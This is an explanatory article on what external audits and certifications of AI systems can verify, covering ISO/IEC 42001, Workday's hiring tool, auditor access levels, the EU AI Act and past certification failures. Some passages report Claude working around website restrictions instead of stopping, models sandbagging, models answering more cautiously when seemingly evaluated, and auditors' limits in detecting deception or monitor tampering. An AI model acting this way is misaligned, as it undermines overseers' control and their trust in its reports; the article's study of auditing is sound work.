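# Auditing and certifying AI systems: what an external audit can verify and what access it requires

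## What certifying and auditing an AI system mean

Certification and external auditing are two ways for outsiders to check an artificial intelligence (AI) system and the company that built it. In certification, an independent body compares a product, procedure or organisation with fixed requirements and formally states that it meets them. In an audit, an independent party collects evidence on whether particular claims are true or particular requirements are met, and reports its findings. Both practices are far older than AI. Accountants audit company books, and traders who want a fair-trade label regularly undergo audits. AI systems are harder to check than company books or traders because they learn their behaviour from data, change often, and have inner parts that developers usually keep private.

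An employer buying software that sorts job applications may be shown a certificate by the vendor. One such vendor is Workday, whose personnel and finance software more than 11,000 organisations use. In June 2025, Workday (2025) announced that the assessment firm Schellman had certified its "AI governance program" to ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. A second firm, Coalfire, had attested that the programme was in line with a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Four weeks earlier, a federal court in San Francisco had let a job applicant, Derek Mobley, pursue a claim on behalf of many others that Workday's screening tools discriminate against people aged 40 or over. Mobley had to meet only a low standard at that stage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). Workday rejects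 the allegations, as ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reports. More than 15,000 people have since joined the age claim, and Workday has asked the judge to break up the group, with a hearing due in March 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which draws on the court filings.

From the certificate, the employer learns that Workday runs an organised programme for managing AI risk and that an outside firm checked the programme against a published standard. Workday's blog mentions fairness testing as part of what the outside firms validated, so the employer may reasonably expect that somebody at Workday runs such tests. But the employer does not learn the results, or how the tool would rank older applicants for its own vacancies. Workday told the court that the three disputed features came from two different companies and learned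 from different data, and that each customer switches them on and configures them. A certificate for Workday's governance programme is not a finding about any one of those set-ups.

### The vocabulary

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), run the worldwide system of technical standards and share a vocabulary for certification and auditing. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". A requirement is any stated need or expectation, whether detailed or general. The object assessed can be a product, a service, a person, a claim or a management system (an organisation's documented policies, roles and procedures for controlling some matter). The assessment can also show that the object does not meet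 the requirements.

An assessor selects material, examines it by testing, inspection or audit, reviews whether the evidence is adequate, and decides whether the object meets the requirements. If the decision is favourable, the next step is attestation, which means issuing a statement that the requirements are met. The statement is called a declaration if the vendor attests to its own product, and a certification if an independent third party does. Accreditation is a third party's attestation that a certifier or laboratory is itself competent and impartial. Schellman gave Workday a certification, although Workday's announcement used the word "accreditation", which is what a firm like Schellman would seek for itself.

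Every attestation has a scope, the range of objects or characteristics it covers, which a buyer should read before anything else on the certificate. An attestation does not by itself provide a contractual or legal guarantee. The issuer can suspend or withdraw it, and keeps it valid by repeating the checks periodically, a process called surveillance.

The same vocabulary defines an audit as the process of obtaining information about an object and judging objectively "the extent to which specified requirements are fulfilled". The auditor needs the requirements before starting in order to know which information is relevant. ISO/IEC also separate verification, which confirms that a claim about past events or existing results is true, from validation, which confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible. An auditor can verify a vendor's claim that its tool passed a fairness test in March,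 but can only validate the claim that the tool will treat a customer's applicants fairly, however many records from March are available.

AI researchers use some of these words more broadly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies with the most capable models, defines an evaluation as any activity that measures or characterises a system or the organisation operating it. Running a thousand résumés through a ranking tool and counting who advances is an evaluation. Verification means confirming a specific claim, for instance that the vendor ran such a test before release and got the figure it published. Assessment can mean evaluation, verification or both. An audit requires more than a benchmark score. It is a systematic, evidence-based assessment in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies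 and claims so that others can rely on the conclusion.

Brundage and colleagues concede that checking only a company's claims has a weakness, because the company can claim very little. If a developer has said only that it thought about safety before release, an auditor can verify that statement without helping the public much. They therefore want auditors to hold companies to outside standards as well as to the companies' own claims.

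### First, second and third parties

How far to trust an assessment depends partly on who does it. ISO/IEC calls an assessment first-party if the provider of the object carries it out, or hires a consultant to do so and controls the work. A second party has a user's interest in the object, as would the employer in the example, a consumer group, or a regulator enforcing product law on the public's behalf. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the object.

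*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024), a study of what access auditors need, defines the terms differently. An internal auditor belongs to the organisation, an external auditor is an independent party that the organisation hires, and a third-party auditor is an outsider it did not hire, such as a regulator, a journalist or a non-profit. By these definitions, Schellman, which Workday hired, is an external auditor rather than a third party, and a regulator is a third party rather than a second party. Readers who see "third-party audit" in a sales document therefore have reason to ask who paid for it. "External audit" is best used for any examination by a party independent of the developer, with a separate statement of who paid.

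### A yes, or a report

A certificate records that an AI system met requirements set in advance. Its holder can show it to anyone, including people who lack the time or training to read the evidence. An audit produces a report on what the evidence supports. Brundage and colleagues propose that the report state its scope, its conclusions and the reasoning behind them, the conditions under which they hold, its recommendations, and an assurance level, which is a stated degree of confidence. The full report might go to the company's board and a shortened version to the public.

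A tool that ranks job applicants might advance 25 per cent of the men and 15 per cent of the women. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb used by American regulators, a selection rate below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate is a sign of unfair impact. The women's rate is 60 per cent of the men's, so a certifier applying the rule would refuse the certificate and could do so without investigating further. If the ratio were 81 per cent, the tool would get the same certificate as one with no gap. An auditor would report both rates, the number of applicants behind them and the jobs they applied for, and would say whether the gap might have some other cause.

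Auditing and certification overlap because audits often supply the evidence on which a certifier decides. Coalfire's managing principal said that Workday had "provided clear documentation and evidence to substantiate its AI risk practices", which describes audit work. An employer who sees only the resulting attestation learns the decision but not the findings. Some audits are nearly as standardised as certification. New York City requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools before first use and every year after, with a public summary, as Cen and Alur describe. That law covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so an employer could hold a current audit and know nothing about age bias, the subject of Mobley's collective claim.

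The result of an audit depends heavily on the criterion, the rule or threshold against which the auditor judges a claim. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a tool in the US criminal justice system that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the tool discriminated against Black defendants, citing racial disparities in false positives, the people marked as high-risk who did not reoffend. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated, so that a given score meant the same risk whatever the defendant's race.

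A tool can be fair by one criterion and unfair by another. Suppose a tool marks people as high-risk or low-risk in two groups of 100. In each group, 60 per cent of those marked high-risk reoffend, as do 20 per cent of those marked low-risk. The tool marks 50 people high-risk in the first group and 20 in the second. In the first group, 20 of the 60 people who do not reoffend were marked high-risk, a false positive rate of 33 per cent. In the second, the rate is 8 out of 72, or 11 per cent. The tool is perfectly calibrated between the groups, but its false positive rate is three times as high in the first. An auditor's report that such a tool is "fair" is therefore uninformative unless it names the criterion.

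### What a trained model is made of

A trained model is a long calculation. A toy version might score applicants on two facts, the number of required skills on the résumé and the years since graduation:

score = w₁ × skills + w₂ × years since graduation

The numbers w₁ and w₂ are the weights, which a program sets using training data gathered by the developer. Here the data might be several thousand old applications, each marked with whether the employer hired the applicant. The weights start at arbitrary values, and the program compares the model's output with the recorded decisions. For each weight, it calculates a gradient, which is how fast the error would change if that weight moved a little, and shifts the weight in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many times. If the employer used to favour recent graduates, w₂ will probably come out negative.

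Suppose training ends with w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = −0.1. An applicant with six of the skills who graduated 25 years ago scores 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. The intermediate results, 3 and −2.5, correspond to activations, the numbers a model computes anew for each input while its weights stay the same. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into an output probability of 0.62. An equally skilled applicant who graduated five years ago gets 0.92. The recruiter may see only "advance" or "reject".

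The source code of this model is the line of arithmetic above and the program that did the training. An auditor could read all of it without learning whether the model marks older people down, because that depends on w₂, which came from the data. If the same training program were run on the records of an employer that didn't mark older people down, w₂ might be zero, and both applicants would then get 0.95. The code is still useful for learning how the developer built the model, but an auditor needs other evidence to find out how the model behaves.

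Reading the weights would settle the question in the toy, but real models are harder to interpret. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, has billions of weights with no labels for what each one does, and its output probabilities are spread over the many thousands of word fragments that could come next. Developers also keep changing the weights after the main training, and can do so without changing the code that describes the model's structure. One way is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples to adapt a model to a task or to suppress something it does. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety measures.

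### Four kinds of access

An auditor's access is how much of this the auditor can see, and Casper and colleagues sort it into four kinds. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. Cen and Alur compare it to using ChatGPT or Google Search. An auditor of the hiring tool could submit pairs of résumés that differ only in graduation year and count how often the decision changes.

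Grey-box access also lets an auditor see some of the system's internals, such as output probabilities, some activations, or the reasoning text that some models write before they answer. In the toy case, two applicants might both get "advance", one with a probability of 0.62 and the other with 0.92. An auditor would see that difference with grey-box access but not with black-box access.

White-box access lets the auditor inspect and compute with the weights, activations and gradients, and fine-tune the model. The auditor could, for example, test whether an applicant's age can be recovered from the activations even when the résumé gives no date of birth. If it cannot, that is stronger evidence against age bias than any number of clean test pairs. Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box access" for an intermediate arrangement in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model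 through the developer's computers but cannot copy the weights.

Outside-the-box access covers everything around the model: code, training data, documents, logs, internal test results and staff. An auditor might go through the old hiring records used as training data and find that hardly anyone over 50 got an interview. A published summary sheet also counts, as do the board minutes, approval emails and employee interviews that Brundage and colleagues list.

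Outside-the-box access is separate from the other three kinds of access, rather than a level above them. An auditor can have all of a model's weights without being able to examine its training data, or have all the documents without being able to query the model. Brundage and colleagues include training data in their definition of white-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues class it as outside-the-box. Separating the two kinds of access is more practical because a developer can grant either one and refuse the other.

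Most outsiders get the least access to an AI system. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, a company's internal teams usually have white-box access, trusted outside auditors have grey-box access, regulators have one or the other, and independent researchers and ordinary users have black-box access. Brundage and colleagues report that black-box access was still typical of most third-party evaluations at the start of 2026. The employer with the certificate also has only black-box access, so it can test the tool with invented résumés if the contract allows it.

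## Deciding between a certificate and an audit

Whether the employer should rely on Workday's certificate or ask for an audit of the hiring tool depends on what the certifier examined.

### How a company earns the certificate

To meet ISO/IEC 42001, a company puts people in charge of its AI work, writes policies for it, assesses the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, audits itself and keeps records of each step. It then hires a certifier. Buyers should check that the certifier is accredited, because a firm can sell certificates even if no one has assessed its competence.

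Accredited certifiers follow two standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers management systems of every kind, from product quality to information security. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for AI because, according to ISO (2025), auditors need specialised knowledge of matters such as ethics, data quality and transparency. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025), the British edition, links the need for these competence rules to the newness of the market. ISO/IEC 42006 came out in July 2025, a month after Workday announced its certificate, so Schellman did the audit for that certificate before the standard was final.

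Under the general rulebook, the first audit has two stages. The auditors first read the company's documents to see whether the management system is complete on paper and ready for a full audit. They then visit, interview staff and check records to see whether people follow the written procedures. If the company has many offices, the auditors may visit only some of them. ISO/IEC (2025) includes rules for sampling sites and auditing remotely, and a mandatory annex, followed by worked examples, governs how much time the auditors must spend. Once the company has dealt with any serious faults, people at the certifier who took no part in the audit decide whether to issue the certificate. The certificate lasts three years. The auditors return at least once a year for a shorter surveillance audit, and the company must pass a renewal audit before the certificate expires. Between visits, the certifier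 can order a special audit or narrow the certificate's scope.

Sampling keeps the audit affordable, but it lets faults through. Suppose a vendor has 40 AI features and never assessed the effects of four of them. If an auditor picks eight features at random and asks for their assessments, the chance of missing all four is (32 × 31 × 30 × 29) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37), or 39 per cent. An auditor who does pick one of the four learns that somebody skipped an assessment, which is a fault in the procedure, but the standard does not require the auditor to measure whether the feature marks down older applicants.

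### Certifying a product instead

A product certifier tests the product itself. Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, gives the example of vacuum cleaners, whose batteries independent laboratories test to make sure they don't catch fire (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). A laboratory can run abuse tests on a hundred batteries, count how many catch fire and compare that number with a limit. Later batteries of the same design should behave much like the ones it tested.

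For the hiring tool, a product certificate might state that version 4.2, run on a fixed set of test résumés, advanced older applicants at no less than 80 per cent of the rate for younger ones. The employer would learn far more about age bias from this than from an ISO/IEC 42001 management-system certificate. But the product certificate would stop being informative as soon as the vendor retrained the tool. The management-system certificate would remain valid because it covers the vendor's procedure for retraining, not the tool that the procedure produces.

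The two kinds can be combined. Product certifiers follow a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17065, and ISO notes that schemes for certifying AI products can incorporate the AI rules for management-system auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a scheme that combines an accountant's report on a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, which the assessors repeat every quarter. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, and so has an interest in such schemes. Still, quarterly tests make sense for software that changes between yearly visits.

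### The two routes in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system's provider (roughly, the company that sells it under its own name) puts it on the market. The Act provides two routes for the assessment.

In the internal-control route, the provider assesses itself, with no outsider involved. It checks its quality management system against the Act, examines its technical documentation, and confirms that it designed the system, and will monitor it, as the documentation describes. Then it signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU rules. In the other route, the provider goes to a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products before sale. The notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, with some legal rights to see data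 and models, and issues a certificate if both meet the Act's requirements. It then audits the provider periodically.

Most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems must use internal control, including those who sell tools for hiring, education, credit scoring or deciding who gets public benefits. Providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, may choose between the routes if they have fully applied the official European standards, and otherwise generally need a notified body. When AI is part of a product that already has its own safety law, such as a medical device, the provider follows the procedure in that law. Providers assess their own systems for underwriting loans and determining eligibility for benefits, although Kahn describes the Act as requiring an "external" assessment of both. A CE mark on a hiring tool therefore gives an employer only the vendor's own declaration,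 made under a legal duty, that the tool complies.

The employer will also have to wait for it. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which was in force by the end of July, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that one reason for the delay was to let companies have the technical standards before the duties begin. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is voluntary and does not replace either route.

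### Which AI developers hold certificates

Anthropic and Microsoft are among the developers with ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Anthropic announced its certificate and offers the document on its website, and the certificate also appears in the Cloud Security Alliance's public register (*STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC*, 2025). Anthropic lists it on a support page about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work, and sends users of the consumer versions to a different page. Microsoft's certificate covers two office assistants, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, according to its *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview*. Customers may cite the certificate in their compliance work, but Microsoft tells them to hire an assessor for their own organisation and their set-up of the product.

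It is less clear whether OpenAI holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which covers AI management. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* lists four ISO certificates for ChatGPT services, all on security or privacy, but StackPosture, a website that tracks vendors' credentials, marked ISO/IEC 42001 as verified for OpenAI in June 2026. A buyer who cares about this should ask OpenAI for the certificate and read its scope.

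In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic already held its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate at the time. The auditor for that certificate checks whether a company identifies risks, assigns someone to handle them, and investigates and corrects what goes wrong. A model can still get around a restriction at a company that does all of this. Anthropic investigated the incidents, published a report on them, and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, which is the kind of corrective action the standard calls for.

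The certificate did not indicate trouble either. Finding out whether a model works around restrictions requires running it under restrictions and watching what it does, or reviewing logs of its past work. The certifier's job was to check that Anthropic had procedures for such matters. A developer without a certificate could have a model that behaves the same way, or better.

### Three certificates that outsiders checked

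A certificate is useful as a signal only if it separates good from bad. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, wrote this condition down for TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals to websites. Let t mean that a site is trustworthy and s that it has a seal. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a site with a seal is trustworthy is

P(t | s) = P(s | t) P(t) / [P(s | t) P(t) + P(s | not t) P(not t)]

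Seeing a seal raises the probability that a site is trustworthy above its earlier value, P(t), only if trustworthy sites are more likely than untrustworthy ones to hold the seal. In notation, P(s | t) must be greater than P(s | not t).

Edelman checked this on about half a million popular websites, using data from SiteAdvisor. The firm's software gave each site a fresh email address and counted the junk mail that followed, and installed each site's downloads on a separate virtual computer to look for spyware. Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4 per cent) were untrustworthy, compared with 13,148 (2.5 per cent) of the 528,457 without one. Only 0.17 per cent of the trustworthy sites held a seal, against 0.38 per cent of the untrustworthy ones, so the seal was evidence against the site. The gap remained when Edelman allowed for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at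 sites with downloads or sign-up forms.

Edelman attributes this to adverse selection. Untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe did little to keep them out. It relied mainly on applicants' assessments of themselves, and by one count had revoked two certificates in ten years. BBBOnLine, a stricter competitor, had only 3 untrustworthy sites out of 287, although the numbers are too small to rule out chance. TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study, replying that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every successful applicant had to change something first. Neither claim conflicts with Edelman's figures, since a certifier can reject one applicant in eight and still end up with sites that are less trustworthy than average.

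A better objection is that SiteAdvisor tested for things TRUSTe had never promised. TRUSTe's rules did not restrict spyware or the number of emails a site could send. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, answered that visitors took the seal as a sign of good conduct in general. That seems right. An employer makes the same mistake as those visitors when they read "responsible AI" on a certificate and conclude that the hiring tool is fair.

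The certificate for the French breast-implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) covered the right subject, but the certifier did not look where the fault was. PIP had hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. Between 1998 and 2008, the firm visited PIP eight times, always by appointment, and never inspected its business records or had the implants examined, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017). In 2010, the French authorities found that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone. About 300,000 women had received them, according to DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017).

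One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland in Germany for €40,000, arguing that checking the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP wasn't using the approved silicone. The German courts asked the EU court what a notified body had to do. The EU court answered that the body had to audit the quality system, visit the premises, examine the design documents and keep checking that the manufacturer followed the approved system. The law allowed it to turn up unannounced, order tests and demand any data it needed, but it had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. It had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations only if there was evidence that a device might break the rules.

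This rule can fail when the evidence is in records the certifier has no duty to open. PIP's invoices would have triggered a duty to investigate, but TÜV Rheinland did not have to read them unless it already had cause for suspicion. The court also held that a notified body's work was meant to protect patients, and left each country to decide whether patients could claim damages from a notified body that had been careless. National courts had already disagreed about TÜV Rheinland's liability. According to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*, a French court found it liable in 2013, while German courts had until then found that it was not.

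The closest comparison between a certificate and an audit comes from California, where outsiders examined voting systems already certified for use in the state. In 2007, Debra Bowen, the state's chief election official, hired computer scientists led by the University of California to examine systems from Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. Some teams attacked the machines, while others read the documents or the source code.

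Eight reviewers spent about six weeks in a locked and alarmed room examining Sequoia's more than 800,000 lines of code, concentrating on the parts that mattered most for security rather than reading every line. Blaze, Cordero and colleagues (2007), in *Source Code Review of the Sequoia Voting System*, reported that no mechanism for transmitting results or updating software had reliable protection against tampering. The keys that protected the results were written permanently into the software and were apparently the same in every machine Sequoia sold, so anyone who obtained a machine in another state could extract the keys used in California. The other two systems were no better. Wagner, in *Report on the California top-to-bottom review*, told colleagues that one of Diebold's passwords was "diebold", and that one person without special access could plant a virus that would spread to every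 machine in a county.

The paperwork for Diebold's system, which two federal testing laboratories had examined, partly explains how these systems had passed. Hoke and Kettyle (2007), in *Documentation Assessment of the Diebold Voting System*, found that the laboratory responsible for hardware had been reasonably thorough. The laboratory responsible for software had reported a complex evaluation in 16 pages, with too little detail on its methods and results for a reader to judge whether the system met the federal standards. The system that Diebold supplied for the review also differed from the certified one, with many of its security settings switched off.

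The reviewers found weaknesses but did not show that anyone had used them to steal an election. *Overview of Red Team Reports* (Bishop, 2007) explains that the attackers ignored any safeguards that counties might have added, such as seals and guards, and Blaze and colleagues did not check that the code they read was the code in the machines. Even so, the findings were serious enough that Bowen withdrew approval of all three systems and restored it only under stricter conditions, according to the California Secretary of State's *Top-to-Bottom Review*.

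### What certificates do well

TRUSTe, PIP and the voting machines are well known because something was wrong with them, so they don't show how often certificates fail. One good argument for certificates is cost. Reviewing the Sequoia code alone took eight specialists six weeks. A firm with 50 employees will not pay for that each time it buys software, and a vendor with 10,000 customers could not handle 10,000 audits. With a certificate, one examination serves every customer. A small buyer that could not afford to commission an audit of Microsoft can look up a certificate in minutes.

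Certificates are also easier to compare. Two vendors with accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificates have met the same written requirements, and their auditors follow the same rules on competence, conflicts of interest and audit time. Audits of AI companies have no shared minimum standard. In September 2026, the White House and several large AI companies agreed on an accord that calls for outside auditors or evaluators but doesn't define who is qualified or what independence means. Desai points out that two developers could honour the accord with assessments of very different rigour. An audit can also focus on the wrong thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed assessments may protect AI companies more than people, and judges that New York City's compulsory audits of hiring tools were too narrow to change employers'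 behaviour much.

Certificates and audits also differ in legal effect. A critical audit report may embarrass a vendor, but losing a compulsory certificate stops its sales. This gives the issuing authority leverage over the vendor, which California used. A fourth company, ES&S, lost its approval for giving the reviewers access late, according to ABC News' *California Challenges E-Voting Systems*. California has since made the audit part of certification. The California Secretary of State's *Voting System Approval* lists a full source-code review and attempts to break into the system among the steps before any approval. The value of a certificate depends on the examination behind it, which can be thorough, as in California, but is more often cheap and shallow.

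Private buyers can create the same pressure, though less strongly. Kahn reports that Brundage expects large customers, insurers and investors to start demanding audits before they buy, insure or fund. They could as easily demand certificates, and probably will where a certificate is enough.

### Three tests

Without an agreed requirement that somebody can measure, a certifier can only certify procedures. An auditor can propose a criterion, defend it, and report the result in a form that readers who prefer another criterion can still use. Batteries have agreed, measurable requirements, and hiring tools have the four-fifths rule, which is crude but gives a number. For AI agents, there is no agreed limit on how often they may work around a restriction, and no agreed way to count how often they do.

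If the product changes often, the buyer needs either tests repeated after each change or an audit of the version in use. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate lasts three years, during which a developer may replace its model several times. The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, but not after changes that the provider planned and documented at the start. A test of Workday's standard configuration also may not apply to the employer's own settings.

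*If the product had already failed, would the failure show in what the certifier examined?* This is the most useful of the three tests, and a buyer can apply it without technical knowledge. The buyer picks a specific failure and guesses where its traces would be. The traces of PIP's failure were in its invoices and implants, and TÜV Rheinland examined neither. The traces of Sequoia's failure were in the code. If a company has nobody in charge of AI risk, or keeps no record of complaints, an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor has a good chance of noticing, because the audit consists of documents and interviews that would show those faults. Age bias would show in the selection rates of older and younger applicants, which the auditor may never ask for. A product test is more likely to reveal the failure, but a manufacturer can still prepare for it, as Volkswagen did with diesel cars that ran cleaner during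 official emissions tests.

A buyer who can answer yes to all three can usually rely on a certificate. When the answers are mixed, as with the hiring tool, a buyer can use both. The employer can accept the certificate for what it covers and pay for an audit of whether the tool, as configured for its own vacancies, treats older applicants fairly.

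## Choosing the claims to check and the access each one needs

Before an auditor can check whether the hiring tool treats older applicants fairly, someone has to define "fairly", specify the version of the tool and decide what result would count as a failure. The claim "the system is safe" needs even more clarification, because it doesn't specify what harm the system is safe from.

The auditor first rewrites the aim as a claim, a statement that could turn out to be false. For the hiring tool, the claim might be that its rejection rate for qualified applicants aged 40 or over is at most five percentage points higher than for qualified younger applicants. The five-point limit is the criterion. The unit of audit, or what the claim is about, could be the vendor's model, the product built around it or the whole company. Here it is the product with the employer's settings, since they affect who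 gets rejected. Before collecting any data, the auditor writes down what evidence would count against the claim.

Small samples make that last step important. Suppose recruiters who can't see the applicants' ages pick out 800 qualified people, half of them aged 40 or over. The tool rejects 60 of the 400 older applicants (15 per cent) and 32 of the 400 younger ones (8 per cent), a gap of seven points. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true gaps that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 2.6 to 11.4 points. Five is inside that range, so the vendor can say the claim still stands. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, the interval would run from 5.6 to 8.4 points and the claim would fail. Unless the two sides agree on the sample size and the confidence level beforehand, each can argue afterwards for the reading it prefers.

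### Compliance and adequacy

An auditor can check compliance, which is whether the developer did what its policy says, and adequacy, which is whether the policy is good enough. Suppose a policy requires one day of testing for cyberattack skills before each release, and the records show a day of testing before every release. The developer complies with the policy, but the policy is inadequate if experts need two weeks to find out what the model can do.

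Compliance is easier to check, and lawmakers have started with it. From January 2028, Illinois will require AI developers with the most capable models and more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, reviewed that argument using both the report and non-public material from Anthropic. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support the claim. An auditor can reach this kind of finding without knowing whether the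 claim is true. The review also had some effect, since METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report in the ways an updated version of the review anticipated.

### Five claims and the access they need

Suppose the vendor builds its hiring tool on its own language model, also sells that model as a general assistant, and makes five claims. The table shows the least access an auditor would need to refute each claim and the access needed to support it.

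| Claim | Least access that can refute it | Access that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| The hiring tool's error gap between older and younger applicants is at most five points | Black-box, with test applicants whose qualifications the auditor knows | Black-box access to the tool as the employer has configured it, plus outside-the-box access to logs of real decisions and applicants' ages |
| The assistant refuses every request for help with making nerve agents | Black-box | Black-box access to the product and to versions without safeguards; white-box access for a more thorough search |
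| The training data contain no records of customers' job applicants | Black-box, if the model recites such a record; otherwise outside-the-box | Outside-the-box: all the training data, and logs linking them to the released model |
| The model has no hidden ability to carry out cyberattacks | Black-box, if a prompt brings the ability out; white-box, if only fine-tuning does | White-box, including fine-tuning, with safeguards removed |
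| The vendor followed its own release policy | Outside-the-box: a single approval record may be enough | Outside-the-box: test logs, decision records and staff interviews |

An outsider can refute the claim about the error gap by running invented résumés through the tool. To support the claim, an auditor needs the employer's records of past decisions, matched with applicants' ages, because invented résumés may differ from those of real applicants.

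An auditor can disprove the refusal claim with one useful answer from the assistant but can't prove it with any number of refusals. If the assistant refuses 300 randomly chosen requests, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that it would refuse at least 99 per cent of requests of the same kind, because a model that answered one request in a hundred would refuse all 300 only about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But someone who wants a nerve agent won't choose requests at random and will keep rewording them until one works. The vendor would do better to claim that three experts tried for 200 hours and failed to get a useful answer, because an auditor can repeat that test.

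The auditor also needs to know which part of the product refuses the requests. If a separate filter blocks them, the model behind it may answer once somebody gets past the filter. Testing a version without the filter would show whether it does. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists a version with neither filters nor training to refuse as one kind of access for outside testers. It also reports that testers received early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking as well as the release candidates.

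For the training data, black-box access is enough only if the model happens to output, word for word, a real applicant's employment history from a record that was never public. Finding no such output is weak evidence that the records weren't used, because models don't reproduce most of their training data. Reading a sample of the data is not much better. If 1,000 applicant records sit among a billion documents, an auditor who reads 100,000 documents at random has less than a one in ten chance of seeing any of them. To support the claim, the auditor has to search all the data, including the fine-tuning data, and confirm from the logs that the vendor trained the released model on those data and no others.

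A hidden ability is one that a model has but does not show in ordinary tests. Bringing it out may take an unusual prompt or some fine-tuning, or the model may be doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A single successful cyberattack refutes the claim that a model cannot carry one out. To support that claim, the auditor has to try hard to draw the ability out and fail, and even then the finding covers only the methods tried. A model may also behave differently for an auditor than for the public. In August 2026, the non-profit laboratory Transluce reported that models answered more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company, although the effects were small on average, according to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*.

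An auditor cannot check the claim about the release policy by examining the model, because the weights don't show who approved the release or when. An approval dated after the launch would refute the claim, but supporting it requires reading the records and talking to the people involved. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need access to people above all, and that a million documents are as useless to them as none. This is slightly overstated, since a single dated approval can settle the matter, but the auditor may need an employee to explain where to find it.

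### The four AI Assurance Levels

People who read a finished audit also need to know how thoroughly the auditor checked. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much the auditor takes on trust. They range from AAL-1, where the auditor largely believes what the company says, to AAL-4, where the auditor assumes that the company may be trying to cheat. Each level includes the access of the levels below it. The table summarises the levels, with the proposal's January 2026 estimates of cost and readiness.

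| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | Queries to several versions of the model, with output probabilities and reasoning text; filters on or off; some internal documents | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs; part of the training data; decision records; interviews across departments | White-box access to all models; all training data; any system, decision or relevant employee | Tamper-evident logs across the company's computers; inspections at short notice |
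| Methods | Private tests for dangerous abilities; limited attempts to break safeguards; review of documents | Repeating some of the company's own tests; longer attacks; checks for sandbagging | Automated monitoring; study of the models' internals; review of major decisions as they happen | Checks on the hardware itself; several independent teams; rewards for whistleblowers |
| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documents | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results; departures from policy in the areas sampled | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
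| Cannot detect | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; secret systems | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Completely new ways of evading checks |
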